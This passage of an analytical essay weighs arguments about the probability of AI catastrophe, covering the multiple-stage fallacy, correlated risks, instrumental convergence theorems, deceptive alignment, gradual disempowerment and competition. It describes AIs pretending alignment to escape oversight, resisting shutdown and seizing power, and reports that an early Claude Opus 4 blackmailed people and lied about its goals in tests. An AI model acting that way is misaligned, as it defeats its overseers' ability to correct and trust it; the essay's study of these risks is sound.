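In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky warned in 2016 against this way of calculating. His main example was an August 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination for president. Silver gave Trump at best an even chance of passing each stage, which makes one in 64 for all six, and put his overall chance at about 2 percent. By March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. On Silver's numbers, he then had a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at about 75 percent.

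The low starting estimate may have been reasonable, since Trump surprised a lot of people. Yudkowsky objects to the 25 percent. If Trump has already beaten his rivals in the early states, Republican voters like him much more than Silver thought, and he will probably do well later too. Silver surely knew that the later chances should take this into account. But it is hard to change your mind as much when you imagine a surprise as you would if it happened.

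Yudkowsky describes two further errors. People forget that there may be another way to reach a stage, or to skip it. They also avoid probabilities close to 0 or 100 percent, so each added stage lowers the final estimate, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to add many. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that such arguments may sound especially convincing to people who have read about the opposite mistake of finding a detailed story too believable.

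Soares tried this on himself. For a three-step version of Carlsmith's argument, he gave probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. He then guessed that the six-step version would give him a lower answer, quickly picked numbers for it, and got 69 percent. The extra steps lowered his answer by eight points, though his beliefs can hardly have changed in between. This is limited evidence, since it rests on one person's quick guesses. He suspected that the same thing had happened to Carlsmith on a larger scale. Giving each step a 50 percent chance would produce about 1.6 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three, and Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between them.

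Carlsmith did write a three-step version, and it also came to about 5 percent. That would be good evidence against Soares's suspicion if Carlsmith had written it first, but he was already used to the six steps and was trying to keep his numbers consistent.

The charge is easy to overuse. Multiplying each chance by the next is correct as long as each one is conditional on everything before it. One reader of Yudkowsky's post recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, routinely broke questions down this way. Others disliked the word "fallacy" because it lets people dismiss an estimate without saying which number is wrong.

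A recent dispute shows why that matters. In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog put the chance of extinction or lasting disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6 percent. He estimated a 90 percent chance that someone builds superintelligent agents, a 30 percent chance that ordinary training fails to align them, a 30 percent chance that better methods fail too, a 40 percent chance that people don't catch the AI and shut it down, and an 80 percent chance that it can then defeat us. He had read about the fallacy and said he was assuming at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed.

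Harms replied that saying so doesn't mean anyone has avoided the errors, and accused the blogger of all three. He objected in particular to the blogger's "outside view" of each step, which means assigning a moderate probability because the question is uncertain. With that method, Harms could give humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, since 99 percent sounds modest enough, and conclude that it has a 63 percent chance of killing us.

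Harms's example is good, but it doesn't show which of the blogger's five numbers should change. The most likely candidates are the third and fourth. If ordinary training has failed to align these systems, then alignment is harder than the blogger expected, and the better methods are more likely to fail too. Suppose we raise the chance that they fail from 30 to 60 percent. Suppose we also raise the chance that people fail to catch the AI from 40 to 70 percent, since misaligned systems that got through both kinds of training might also be good at hiding. The total then goes from 2.6 percent to about 9 percent. The blogger could reply that his numbers already allow for this, but the disagreement would then at least be about AI.

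Harms also names disasters outside the chain, such as people using an obedient AI to commit a horrific act. The blogger had estimated the chance of that separately, at 8 percent, so his 2.6 percent figure leaves out most of the danger he sees from AI.

### What correlation does

Soares has warned others about the multiple-stage fallacy, and he saw that a critic could accuse him of making the same mistake in reverse. If you list enough things that must go right, give each a middling chance, and multiply the results, survival will look hopeless for the same reason that Trump's nomination did. Soares accepted that the conditions are correlated and that our chance of surviving is therefore higher than the product of their probabilities.

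Suppose survival requires three successes, each with a probability of 0.5. If they are independent, all three happen with probability 0.5³, or 0.125. Now suppose that there are two kinds of world, equally likely, and we don't know which is ours. In a competent world, people succeed at each task with probability 0.9, and in an incompetent one with probability 0.1. Each success still has a probability of 0.5 overall. But the chance of all three is now

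0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365,

which is almost three times as high.

We can get the same answer one step at a time, as Yudkowsky recommends. The first success has a probability of 0.5. After one success, we should be 90 percent sure that we live in the competent world, so the second has a probability of 0.82. After two, we should be nearly 99 percent sure, so the third has a probability of 0.89. Multiplying 0.5, 0.82 and 0.89 gives 0.365 again. Using 0.5 for every step would be the mistake that Yudkowsky finds in Silver's article.

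Adding conditions also lowers the chance of survival much less when the conditions are correlated. If survival requires ten independent successes, each with a probability of 0.5, its chance is about one in a thousand, but in the example with two kinds of world, it is still 17 percent. Soares said of his own view that the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about how competent humanity will be, however many problems he lists. He doesn't think that chance is high, mainly because of the response to COVID-19, when the American government at first banned private testing. His estimate depends most on this assumption about competence, which he identified himself, and one pandemic may be weak evidence for it.

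Correlation has the opposite effect on a list of routes to disaster, lowering the chance that at least one of them leads there. Suppose there are three routes, each with a probability of 0.2. If they are independent, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is 1 − 0.8³, or 0.488. If they overlap completely, so that either all of them lead to disaster or none does, the chance is only 0.2. Three stories in which an AI wins by hacking, by manipulating voters and by designing a virus may overlap heavily if all of them require an AI that hides its aims for years. Adding the second and third stories to the first would then raise the total risk by less than if the three were independent.

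So positive correlation favours whichever outcome requires every condition on a list to hold. Multiplying the separate probabilities on Soares's list would understate the chance of survival, and doing the same with Carlsmith's would understate the chance of disaster. When asked what might link his premises, Carlsmith suggested fast takeoff and general incompetence. A third suggestion, that "Eliezer is right about stuff in general", is a different kind of link. How hard alignment is and how soon AI arrives may be causally unrelated, but Eliezer Yudkowsky has made claims about both, and if he turned out to be right about one, we would have some reason to trust him about the other.

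### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories* (2025) begins with an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects us to survive has to reject one of these, and the paper describes two ways to reject each. AI might never become powerful enough, either because the science is too hard (a technical plateau) or because humanity bans the research (a cultural plateau). If AI does become powerful, it might have no goals that lead it to destroy us (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable any system that has such goals (oversight).

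They define destruction as extinction, a drastic fall in the population that lasts thousands of years, or the loss of any meaningful control over our own lives. They don't count a future in which AIs govern while people otherwise live as they please. They also ask about the next few thousand years, whereas Carlsmith stopped at 2070, so their figures should be higher than his even if they agreed with him about everything else.

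Each way of surviving is less plausible over such a long period. A shortage of training data might hold up progress for decades, but a technical plateau would have to last for millennia. Even then, millions of AIs no cleverer than people could be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and the weapons. A ban would also have to hold for thousands of years, although many countries don't agree that there is a danger, the rewards of breaking the ban are huge, and each competitor fears that the others will carry on. Serious accidents could change people's minds, but they might not be enough to bring about a ban, since cars kill more than a million people a year and nobody has banned them.

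For alignment to save us, AIs only have to be indifferent enough to leave us alone. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this would last, partly because AIs might compete with people for resources and resist human control. Whether those familiar reasons are strong enough is a separate dispute about power-seeking. Cappelen and colleagues also argue, more unusually, that a company whose brilliant AI flew off into space and ignored us would have nothing to sell, so it would build one that stayed.

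Cappelen and colleagues object to oversight on the grounds that small risks add up. Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and whenever AIs are safe, companies will be tempted to make them more powerful. If oversight had a 0.1 percent chance of failing fatally each year, we would have only a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. This argument has the same form as Harms's hundred years at 99 percent, and the same weakness, which is that the risks add up like that only if they are largely independent. Suppose there is an even chance that people find a method that never fails, and otherwise the risk is 0.2 percent a year. The average risk at the start is still 0.1 percent, but the chance of lasting a thousand years is now 57 percent, because in half of the cases there is no risk to add up. Cappelen and colleagues do say that the risks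 mustn't be perfectly correlated, but the chance of survival also depends heavily on how correlated they are.

To estimate the danger, they treat the four ways of surviving as layers of protection and multiply the chances that each one fails, given that the previous ones have failed. They illustrate this with five imaginary people:

| | Technical plateau works | Ban works | Alignment works | Oversight works | Humanity is destroyed |
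|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |
| Fan of a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Fan of alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |

They conclude that the danger is probably at least 5 percent. Even if you think a plateau of either kind has an 80 percent chance of saving us, you need to be 75 percent sure that alignment or oversight will work to get the danger down to 5 percent. They think few people who look at the difficulties could be that confident.

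Their arithmetic has two slips, neither of which affects the conclusion. For a hesitant pessimist who gives each layer a 5 to 25 percent chance of working, they report a danger of roughly 24 to 81 percent. The lower figure should be 32 percent, since 0.75⁴ is 0.316. The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, but they write that the optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's. The chances of survival differ by less than a factor of three.

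Whether the layers fail independently matters more. The method doesn't assume that they do, because each number is supposed to be conditional on the earlier failures. But the moderate optimist gives the same 50 percent four times, which makes sense only if three failures in a row are no reason to expect a fourth. Suppose someone isn't sure whether the strong optimist or the pessimist is right, and thinks the two are equally likely. Taken separately, each layer still has a 50 percent chance of working. But the chance that all four fail is the average of 0.01 percent and 65.6 percent, which is about 33 percent rather than 6.25 percent. Once the first layer has failed, the pessimist is probably right, and this person should give the next layer only an 18 percent chance of working.

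The layers can also work against each other. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety device that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the disaster is averted, no ban follows, and ten years later a stronger AI gets past the device and kills everyone. If good oversight makes a ban less likely, then bad oversight makes one more likely, and the two layers will fail together less often than multiplying their chances of failure suggests, which would lower the danger. This effect seems weaker than that of general competence or incompetence, which would affect every layer except the technical plateau, but nobody has measured either.

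### How stories and lists distort judgement

Even with the right formula, people have to supply the numbers, and psychologists have found that the way someone describes the possibilities changes the numbers people give.

In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that adding detail to a story can make it seem more probable. They described Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can't be more probable, but 85 percent of the students chose it. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. Some critics think the students took "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist, but that can't explain another of the studies, in which no one saw both options. At a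 forecasting conference in 1982, one group of professionals estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then break off relations. The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the break alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion followed by the break.

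An invasion gives people a reason for the break, and they seem to judge how coherent the story is instead of how many things have to happen. Readers of the Sable story or AI 2027 may therefore think those particular events are much likelier than they are. In public debate about AI, the detailed stories have mostly been about disaster, but a vivid account of how a company notices trouble, alerts the government and fixes its AI would also seem likelier than it is.

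Listing possibilities can inflate their total as well. In 1994, Tversky and Derek Koehler published support theory, which holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Splitting a description into parts reminds people of cases they had overlooked, so the parts together seem at least as likely as the whole. One group of Stanford students estimated a 58 percent chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73 percent. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32 to 53 percent, so the separate estimates for all deaths added up to well over 100 percent.

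An author who lists a virus, a cyberattack, robot armies and economic collapse will therefore get a higher total for disaster than one who just asks whether AI will kill us. Listing ways to survive has the opposite effect, which favours optimists. *AI Survival Stories* lists four, although its authors hoped the format would put pressure on optimists. If the paper's moderate optimist added a fifth layer and gave it a 50 percent chance of working too, the danger would halve to about 3 percent. The paper does counteract this bias by explaining at length what is wrong with each layer.

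Splitting has the reverse effect when everything on the list has to happen, because each extra item is another probability to multiply by. Someone can therefore get a higher estimate of the risk by splitting up the routes to disaster and the conditions for survival, or a lower one by splitting up the ways to survive and the premises that disaster needs. In this respect, Carlsmith's six premises tend to lower the estimate, and Soares's conditions tend to raise it.

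People also tend to underestimate the possibilities that a list leaves out. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a diagram of the reasons why a car might not start. It had six branches for specific causes, including the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and a seventh for all other problems. People who saw the full tree gave the seventh branch 7.8 percent of the failures. Others saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. They should have put those failures under "other", bringing it to 46.8 percent, but they gave it only 14 percent and spread most of the difference over the branches they could see. Garage mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

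An estimate of the chance of catastrophe will be too low if it leaves out routes to disaster and too high if it leaves out ways to survive. Carlsmith allowed a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit his premises, which may not have been enough, given how the mechanics underestimated what was missing from the fault tree. Cappelen and colleagues mention that one could add a fifth layer for other ways of surviving, but they leave this to the reader. If readers make the same mistake as the people who looked at the fault tree, they will give that layer too little weight as well.

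## Why the paths might converge: the proposed causes

If the stories about AI catastrophe are only examples, something else has to make catastrophe likely. Ronald Fisher could ignore the history of a particular species because he had found a cause that pushes its sex ratio back towards equality. People who expect most paths with advanced AI to end badly have proposed causes too. One is that power helps with almost any goal, so very different AIs would seek it. Another is that training rarely gives an AI the goals its developers intended. A third is that competition pushes firms and states to hand control to AI even if nobody wants the result.

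For each cause, as for Fisher's, we can ask what can vary without changing the outcome, what has to stay fixed, and what would stop it from working.

### Power as a means to most ends

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of instrumental convergence in 2012. He wrote that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things because these would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". His list includes survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. An AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi and one whose goal is to make paperclips would both do better if they kept running and had more computers. Bostrom combines this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

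This cause of convergence allows nearly everything to vary, including the company, the date, the AI's design and even what it wants. Turner, Smith and colleagues turned part of the idea into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021). They consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states, receives a reward in each, and always acts optimally for its rewards. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well the agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible sets of rewards.

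In a simplified version of their example, an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two corners and stay forever in whichever it likes better. Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown gives the agent a single draw, which averages 1/2. In the room it gets the larger of two draws, which averages 2/3, so it has more power there.

The theorem compares the ways of arranging any set of rewards among the states, without assuming that rewards are random. For example, rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be arranged in six ways among shutdown and the two corners. A patient agent, which cares only about where it ends up, will shut down in the two arrangements that put the 3 on shutdown and enter the room in the other four. In general, if one choice leads to a set of options that contains a copy of what the other choice offers, at least as many arrangements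 favour the first choice as the second. This is what "most" reward functions means in the theorem.

More options make the tendency stronger. Turner and Tadepalli showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that in another toy environment, at least three-quarters of the arrangements favour avoiding shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other states within reach, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's real score.

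This cause applies only if the AI has goals about outcomes, keeps them long enough for power to be useful, and looks for good ways to achieve them. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) describes a system that might be useful without meeting the last condition. It is made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north", that together keep a house tidy. Since the system doesn't search for new ways to tidy houses, nothing would lead it to discover that controlling the city would help. But people will pay for AIs that find new ways to reach a goal, so reflexes probably won't satisfy everyone.

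### From useful to catastrophic

Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that AIs would take resources from everyone else. They also noted that designers try to choose good rewards, so an AI's rewards are not an arbitrary pick from the many possible arrangements.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the gap is larger than people realise. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

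1. Power would help agents with a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. They would be likely to pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, but most of the support is for the first. Thorstad writes that he has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Gallow similarly writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would help him with his goals, but trying to become one would take up his time and probably fail.

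Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* questions even the first claim. A goal gives you a reason to do something only if doing it promotes the goal, so wanting to stay dry gives you no reason to put up an umbrella full of holes. Sharadin argues that neither of the main philosophical accounts of "promoting" supports the claim that acting to acquire extreme resources promotes almost any goal.

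The first claim leads to the second only if the AI's chance of success is high enough compared with what it could get peacefully. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0, and its best peaceful option at some number v between them. It gains from trying only if its chance of success is greater than v. If people already give it 90 percent of what it wants, it needs a better than 90 percent chance, but if they give it only 10 percent, an 11 percent chance is enough. Power can be useful to an AI even if a takeover would be hard or the AI would be content without one. An AI that dislikes harming people may also refuse to attempt a takeover even if it is certain to succeed.

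Gallow tries to calculate what an AI would do if we knew nothing about its desires. He imagines a superintelligence, Sia, with desires drawn at random from all possible ones. Overall, he finds that random desires favour choices that leave less to chance, keep Sia's desires as they are, and give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or technology. For example, if Sia's only goal were to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the milk. He concludes that the biases he does find support Bostrom's conclusion only weakly.

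Part of his case is that random desires are as likely to favour any one complete plan as any other. Critics replied that this is the wrong comparison. Suppose Sia has twelve complete plans, each leading to a different outcome. Nine begin with building better tools, and three with getting straight to work. Each plan is equally likely to be her favourite, so there is a three in four chance that her favourite begins with building tools. Instrumental convergence is a claim about steps that many good plans share, so it can be true even when no complete plan is more likely to be favoured than any other.

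The critics are right about this, and Gallow partly concedes it by describing a bias towards having more later choices. The size of the effect in realistic cases remains uncertain. A plan to overpower humanity opens up many later choices, but it also depends on how billions of people react, and the bias Gallow describes against leaving things to chance counts against such a plan. More choices don't always mean a better chance of survival. In a game of Russian roulette where the safe option ends the game and surviving a shot leads to another decision, an agent that favours having more choices would tend to pull the trigger.

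In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the thesis. He holds that an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, including a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes. If one position gives an agent everything another does and extends that range in every direction, an agent with any preferences at all will choose it. But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and then we often can't say which option gives more power.

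An example with four possible outcomes, based on one of Tarsney's proofs, shows why. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3. In a second position, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6. An agent that wants to avoid only one outcome prefers the first position, where it is certain to succeed, to the second, where its chance is 5/6. An agent that wants only one of the four prefers the second, where its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3. No measure of power could predict both choices without information about what the agents want.

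The problem largely disappears when an agent could get absolute power, or something close to it, because that much power would let it get what it wants, whatever that is. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is more informative about an AI with a good chance of controlling everything than about AIs in a crowded world, where seeking power is risky and even the strongest can't get much of it. So instrumental convergence gives much less support to the version of Yudkowsky and Soares's story with thousands of AIs, and they need another cause for that version.

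Tarsney also points out that power doesn't have to come at someone else's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would happily accept whatever another suggests, each has absolute power over the toppings. An AI that gains power reduces ours only when we want different things and neither side will give way.

### The argument from many possible goals

Whether an AI would want different things from us depends on what training does. Yudkowsky has long argued that minds could be extremely varied, and in a passage that Gallow quotes, he describes a map of all possible minds on which humans fit inside a tiny circle in one corner. If an AI's goals could fall anywhere on the map, they would almost certainly miss the small region that people would be happy with. This argument doesn't depend on which wrong goal the AI ends up with. It does depend on developers being unable to control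 an AI's goals well, and on a goal just outside that region being about as bad as one far from it.

One objection is that developers don't pick minds at random from the range of possible minds. Quintin Pope argues in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that we should expect AI systems, like humans, to occupy only a small part of that range. We can use a count of possible goals to estimate how likely each kind is only if we also know how training affects which goals an AI ends up with.

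Thorstad raises the same problem for the theorem about rewards, which depends on swapping the values of different outcomes. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers gives a person who hates helping old ladies and mildly enjoys robbing them. Such a person is possible, but it isn't just luck that Thorstad turned out differently. Each further crime he could commit, such as blackmail or murder, adds more swapped sets of values that favour crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to have become a criminal.

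He also challenges the counting with a thought experiment. Suppose we replace shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move through but never leave, doing something harmless in each, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If AIs really would go, we could remove the danger by telling them about Dreamland. If they wouldn't, because any sensible agent would regard all that sheep-counting as much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents want, and so to whether they would resist shutdown.

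The second half of this dilemma is the more serious objection, for the same reason that splitting one story of catastrophe into fifty doesn't make catastrophe more likely. But people who believe in instrumental convergence don't have to count states. They can argue from what an AI wants, since one that wants to make paperclips can't do so after shutdown or from inside Dreamland. So the argument can work without counting if training produces AIs with strong goals about the outside world.

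Thorstad notes that an AI could be misaligned without giving anyone reason to worry, for example by valuing green tea slightly too much. To be dangerous in the relevant way, it would have to care far too little about people losing control, or care about something else so much that it outweighed this. Grace adds that humans disagree about values too, so the target is a range of values rather than one exact set. An AI whose values fell within the normal human range might be no worse for you than a future that other people decide.

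Yudkowsky thinks that small omissions from an AI's values can be disastrous. An AI that lacked boredom, for example, might fill the future with repetitions of a single wonderful moment. Grace replies that leaving the nose out of a face ruins it too, but programs that learn from thousands of photographs rarely leave out the nose. People leave out whole components when they write a list from memory, but developers no longer specify an AI's values that way.

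This is a good reason to expect AIs to understand human values, but a weaker reason to expect them to act on those values. We can look at a picture and see whether the nose is there, but developers mostly judge a system's goals from its behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Grace recognises one such case, in which an AI understands its situation and pretends to have the intended values so that people will release it, while its real goals could be almost anything.

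### Does training end in the same place?

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argues in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that this kind of pretence is the default result of machine learning. He borrows an analogy from Buck Shlegeris in which God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he wants the same things as God. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to find out what it commands and do that. Blaise Pascal follows it because he doesn't want to go to hell. God can't tell the three apart by how well they obey.

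An AI like Pascal is deceptively aligned, meaning that it behaves well in training to get something else later. Since all three understand the Bible perfectly, we can't tell which of them an AI resembles by showing that it understands what we want. That weakens one of Thorstad's replies, which relies on a language model giving sound moral reasons not to infect people with tumours for the sake of cancer research.

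Which of the three we get may depend on accidents early in training. With high path dependence, developers could train the same system twice and get very different results. As evidence, Hubinger cited researchers who repeatedly trained the language model BERT on identical data and found that the copies sometimes handled new tasks alike and sometimes completely differently. With low path dependence, training settles on the simplest solution that fits the data, whatever happened along the way. In grokking, for example, a network fails at arithmetic for a very long time and then learns exactly the right method. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but thought both were plausible.

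Low path dependence is convergence on a small scale. It would mean that the details of a training run don't matter much, but every run could still end with a Luther, so Hubinger needs a separate argument that the result will be a Pascal. If path dependence is high, he argues, an AI will learn a great deal about the world, including its own training, before it has perfected its goals, which makes a Jesus unlikely. A Luther must learn exactly whose wishes to follow, and early approximations can go wrong, as when a duckling takes the first creature it sees for its mother. A Pascal can want almost anything, since any long-term goal gives it a reason to work out what its trainers want and do it for now.

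This is a plausible description of what might happen, but it relies on guesses about which steps are easy for a training process, and other people have guessed very differently. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, argues that an AI needs several properties at once to deceive its trainers in this way, and that developers are aiming for models that follow directions within ethical limits. By contrast, Cold Takes' *Appendices* to a post on AI takeover predict that a takeover will eventually happen if developers keep scaling up training on human feedback and automated rewards, even if they test for bad behaviour and train it away. People might avoid this if they became worried enough to switch to another strategy, so the paths converge only while the method stays roughly the same.

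Path dependence also affects what happens when many companies train AIs. Suppose ten companies each have a 30 percent chance of producing an AI with dangerous goals. If they use similar methods and path dependence is low, their AIs may all turn out the same way, with a 30 percent chance that all ten are dangerous and a 70 percent chance that none is. If the results are independent, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one is dangerous and almost no chance that all of them are. Independent results are much worse if one dangerous AI is enough to cause a catastrophe, but much better if the safe AIs can keep the dangerous ones in check.

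### Competition

Both of the causes so far require AIs that have the wrong goals. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Andrew Critch, one of Turner's co-authors on the theorem, described a danger that doesn't. In his story, companies buy software that does the work of managers. Companies that replace more of their staff outcompete the others, and before long automated companies trade mainly with each other, in ways too fast and complicated for humans to follow. They gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and breathable air.

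Critch then varies the story, for example by having companies automate engineering before management, and it ends the same way. No particular company or AI matters, because if one dropped out, another would take its place. He calls such a process "robust" and "agent-agnostic".

Of the three causes, this one is the most like Fisher's, because companies that deviate do worse in the market. A company that keeps its human managers pays more for slower decisions and loses customers. But the strength of the pressure depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose automated firms make up 1 percent of an economy and grow by 10 percent a year while the rest grows by 5 percent. They would need about 99 years to make up half of the economy. If they grew by 30 percent a year, they would need about 22. People would have far more time to respond in the first case, and in either case a tax or a law that removed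 the advantage would stop the process.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend the argument from companies to culture and government in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and states have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AIs fill these roles better and more cheaply, human welfare will depend much more on deliberate controls such as voting. Those controls may weaken too, because businesses that profit from AI can spend money to change laws and opinions. On this account, people could lose influence without any AI deceiving them or seizing power.

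So the AIs can be perfectly obedient and vary widely. But the argument does require that they outperform people at nearly everything, including making decisions, that rivals can't agree on limits, and that people can't use their property and votes to stay in charge. The last condition is the easiest to doubt. Retired people do no paid work and still have pensions and votes, and a whole society might be able to live like that. But the institutions that protect pensioners still depend on other people's work, and we have no experience of a state that doesn't need human work at all.

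### One ending or several?

These three causes interact. A deliberate takeover requires an AI with the wrong goals, a good enough reason to act on them, and the ability to win. An AI with odd goals but no reason to seek power is just a faulty product, and one that seeks power to help people might do no harm. Competition can remove human control even if AIs have neither the wrong goals nor a reason to seek power, but it can also make a takeover more likely by rushing the companies that train them.

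The proposed causes converge in the general sense that all of them could end in what writers call loss of human control, but the endings are quite different in detail. An AI that takes over might kill everyone quickly to remove a threat. Gradual disempowerment could leave people comfortable for generations, and in Critch's version they die only after the machines have damaged the environment. People may also have years in which they can see what is happening and object to it.

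The difference also matters for prevention, because a remedy for one problem can make another worse. If every AI did exactly what its owner asked, we wouldn't need to fear a rebellion, but companies would have even more reason to replace their staff. Limiting advanced AI to a single developer would reduce competition, but it might also give an AI a real chance at near-absolute power, the situation in which Tarsney finds instrumental convergence most informative. So adding the probabilities of these outcomes doesn't tell us which policy to choose.

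### Causes that push towards safety

If a few strong pressures can make different paths converge on catastrophe, other pressures, such as commercial ones, might make them converge on safety. Grace argues that if AIs that relentlessly maximise a goal tend to cause disasters, they will also cause smaller problems for their users, so customers will prefer something less extreme. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in ways nobody foresaw. Courts and regulators can add to this pressure by making companies pay for the damage they do.

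This cause also works regardless of which company has the accident or what the AI was trying to do, as long as people notice the failure, survive it and trace it to its source, and the losses fall on somebody who can fix it. Grace concedes that some harms will fall on outsiders, so companies will probably build more goal-driven AIs than would be best for society. Deceptive alignment is a harder case, because an AI that behaves like Pascal gives its customers nothing to complain about. Commercial pressure may even favor AIs that hide their goals well.

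Instrumental reasoning can also favour cooperation. Sharadin notes that long before Bostrom, philosophers used convergent reasons to reach more hopeful conclusions. On one reading of Kant, everyone has a reason to want a world where people help each other, because creatures with limited abilities will sometimes need help whatever their goals are. John Rawls argued that people would agree on fair institutions because certain basic goods are useful for almost any life plan.

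Bostrom answers, in a passage Sharadin quotes, that an AI that cooperates only because cooperation serves its goals will stop when it no longer does. That is true, but Kant's argument and Bostrom's are consistent. Both start from the fact that some means are useful for almost any goal. These include the goodwill of others if an agent depends on them, and may include their resources if it can do without them. Which conclusion applies to an AI depends on how much it needs us.

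Cooperation and the pressure to fix failures therefore resemble what Elliott Sober calls a local equilibrium, which a system reaches only from within a certain range. As long as AIs need people and people run the courts, failures tend to get fixed. If AIs stopped needing people, or people lost control of the courts, the same failures might go uncorrected and make later ones worse. Small events could then determine which of these happens. An early accident that harmed thousands of people might lead to rules that keep AI within the safe range. Ten years without a serious incident could instead persuade people to give up their controls on AIs, even if the AIs had behaved well only because those controls made it in their interest.

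## What evidence could show convergence or refute it

If an author can replace any story or cause that a critic rules out, it's hard to see what could count against the conclusion. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu make this objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory with testable consequences for existing AIs, not for a murderous superintelligence as proof, and they can't find such a theory in the book. Its chapter on why training goes wrong contains a dialogue between two aliens and several sketches about a fictional AI called Mink, but almost no research on real systems.

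Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that never came up in its training, and they rarely catch it plotting to kill anyone. Barnett and his co-authors count this as evidence against the book's theory. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models or how easily companies would get such capable systems to behave in a friendly way, and then said their theory had been compatible with both all along.

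Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, recommends 1a3orn's essay *On Those Undefeatable Arguments for AI Doom* for showing that having many arguments for a view doesn't in itself count in its favor. Gyges thinks people believe in inevitable doom more because the idea is compelling than because any particular argument persuaded them, and names two developments that should have made them less sure: training an advanced AI takes too much computing power for anyone to do it in a basement, and conveying human values to a language model has turned out to be fairly easy. According to Gyges, neither has changed the pessimists' minds.

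Both developments are fair tests of particular premises. A secret basement project was one way a sudden takeoff could happen, so ruling it out should lower the estimated risk by the share that depended on it. The ease of conveying values to an AI is less decisive, because an AI can understand what people value without acting on it.

*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* agrees that a theory needs testable predictions about earlier systems, but doesn't hold the variety of arguments against the pessimists, because the field is too young to have settled on one. It does treat the variety as a reason to be wary of high probabilities. 1a3orn offers a less flattering explanation for arguments that seem to survive every objection, in a remark quoted in the discussion of *But have they engaged with the arguments?* If a movement's reasoning has a weak step, it will hear fewer objections to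 the later steps. Presumably the people who would have raised them have already left. The same could happen among optimists at an AI company.

### Six cases of misbehaviour

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence from existing systems, though most of it is outside the book. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, on the book's website, they list six cases:

- In tests, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people, lied about its goals and tried to write self-spreading malware.
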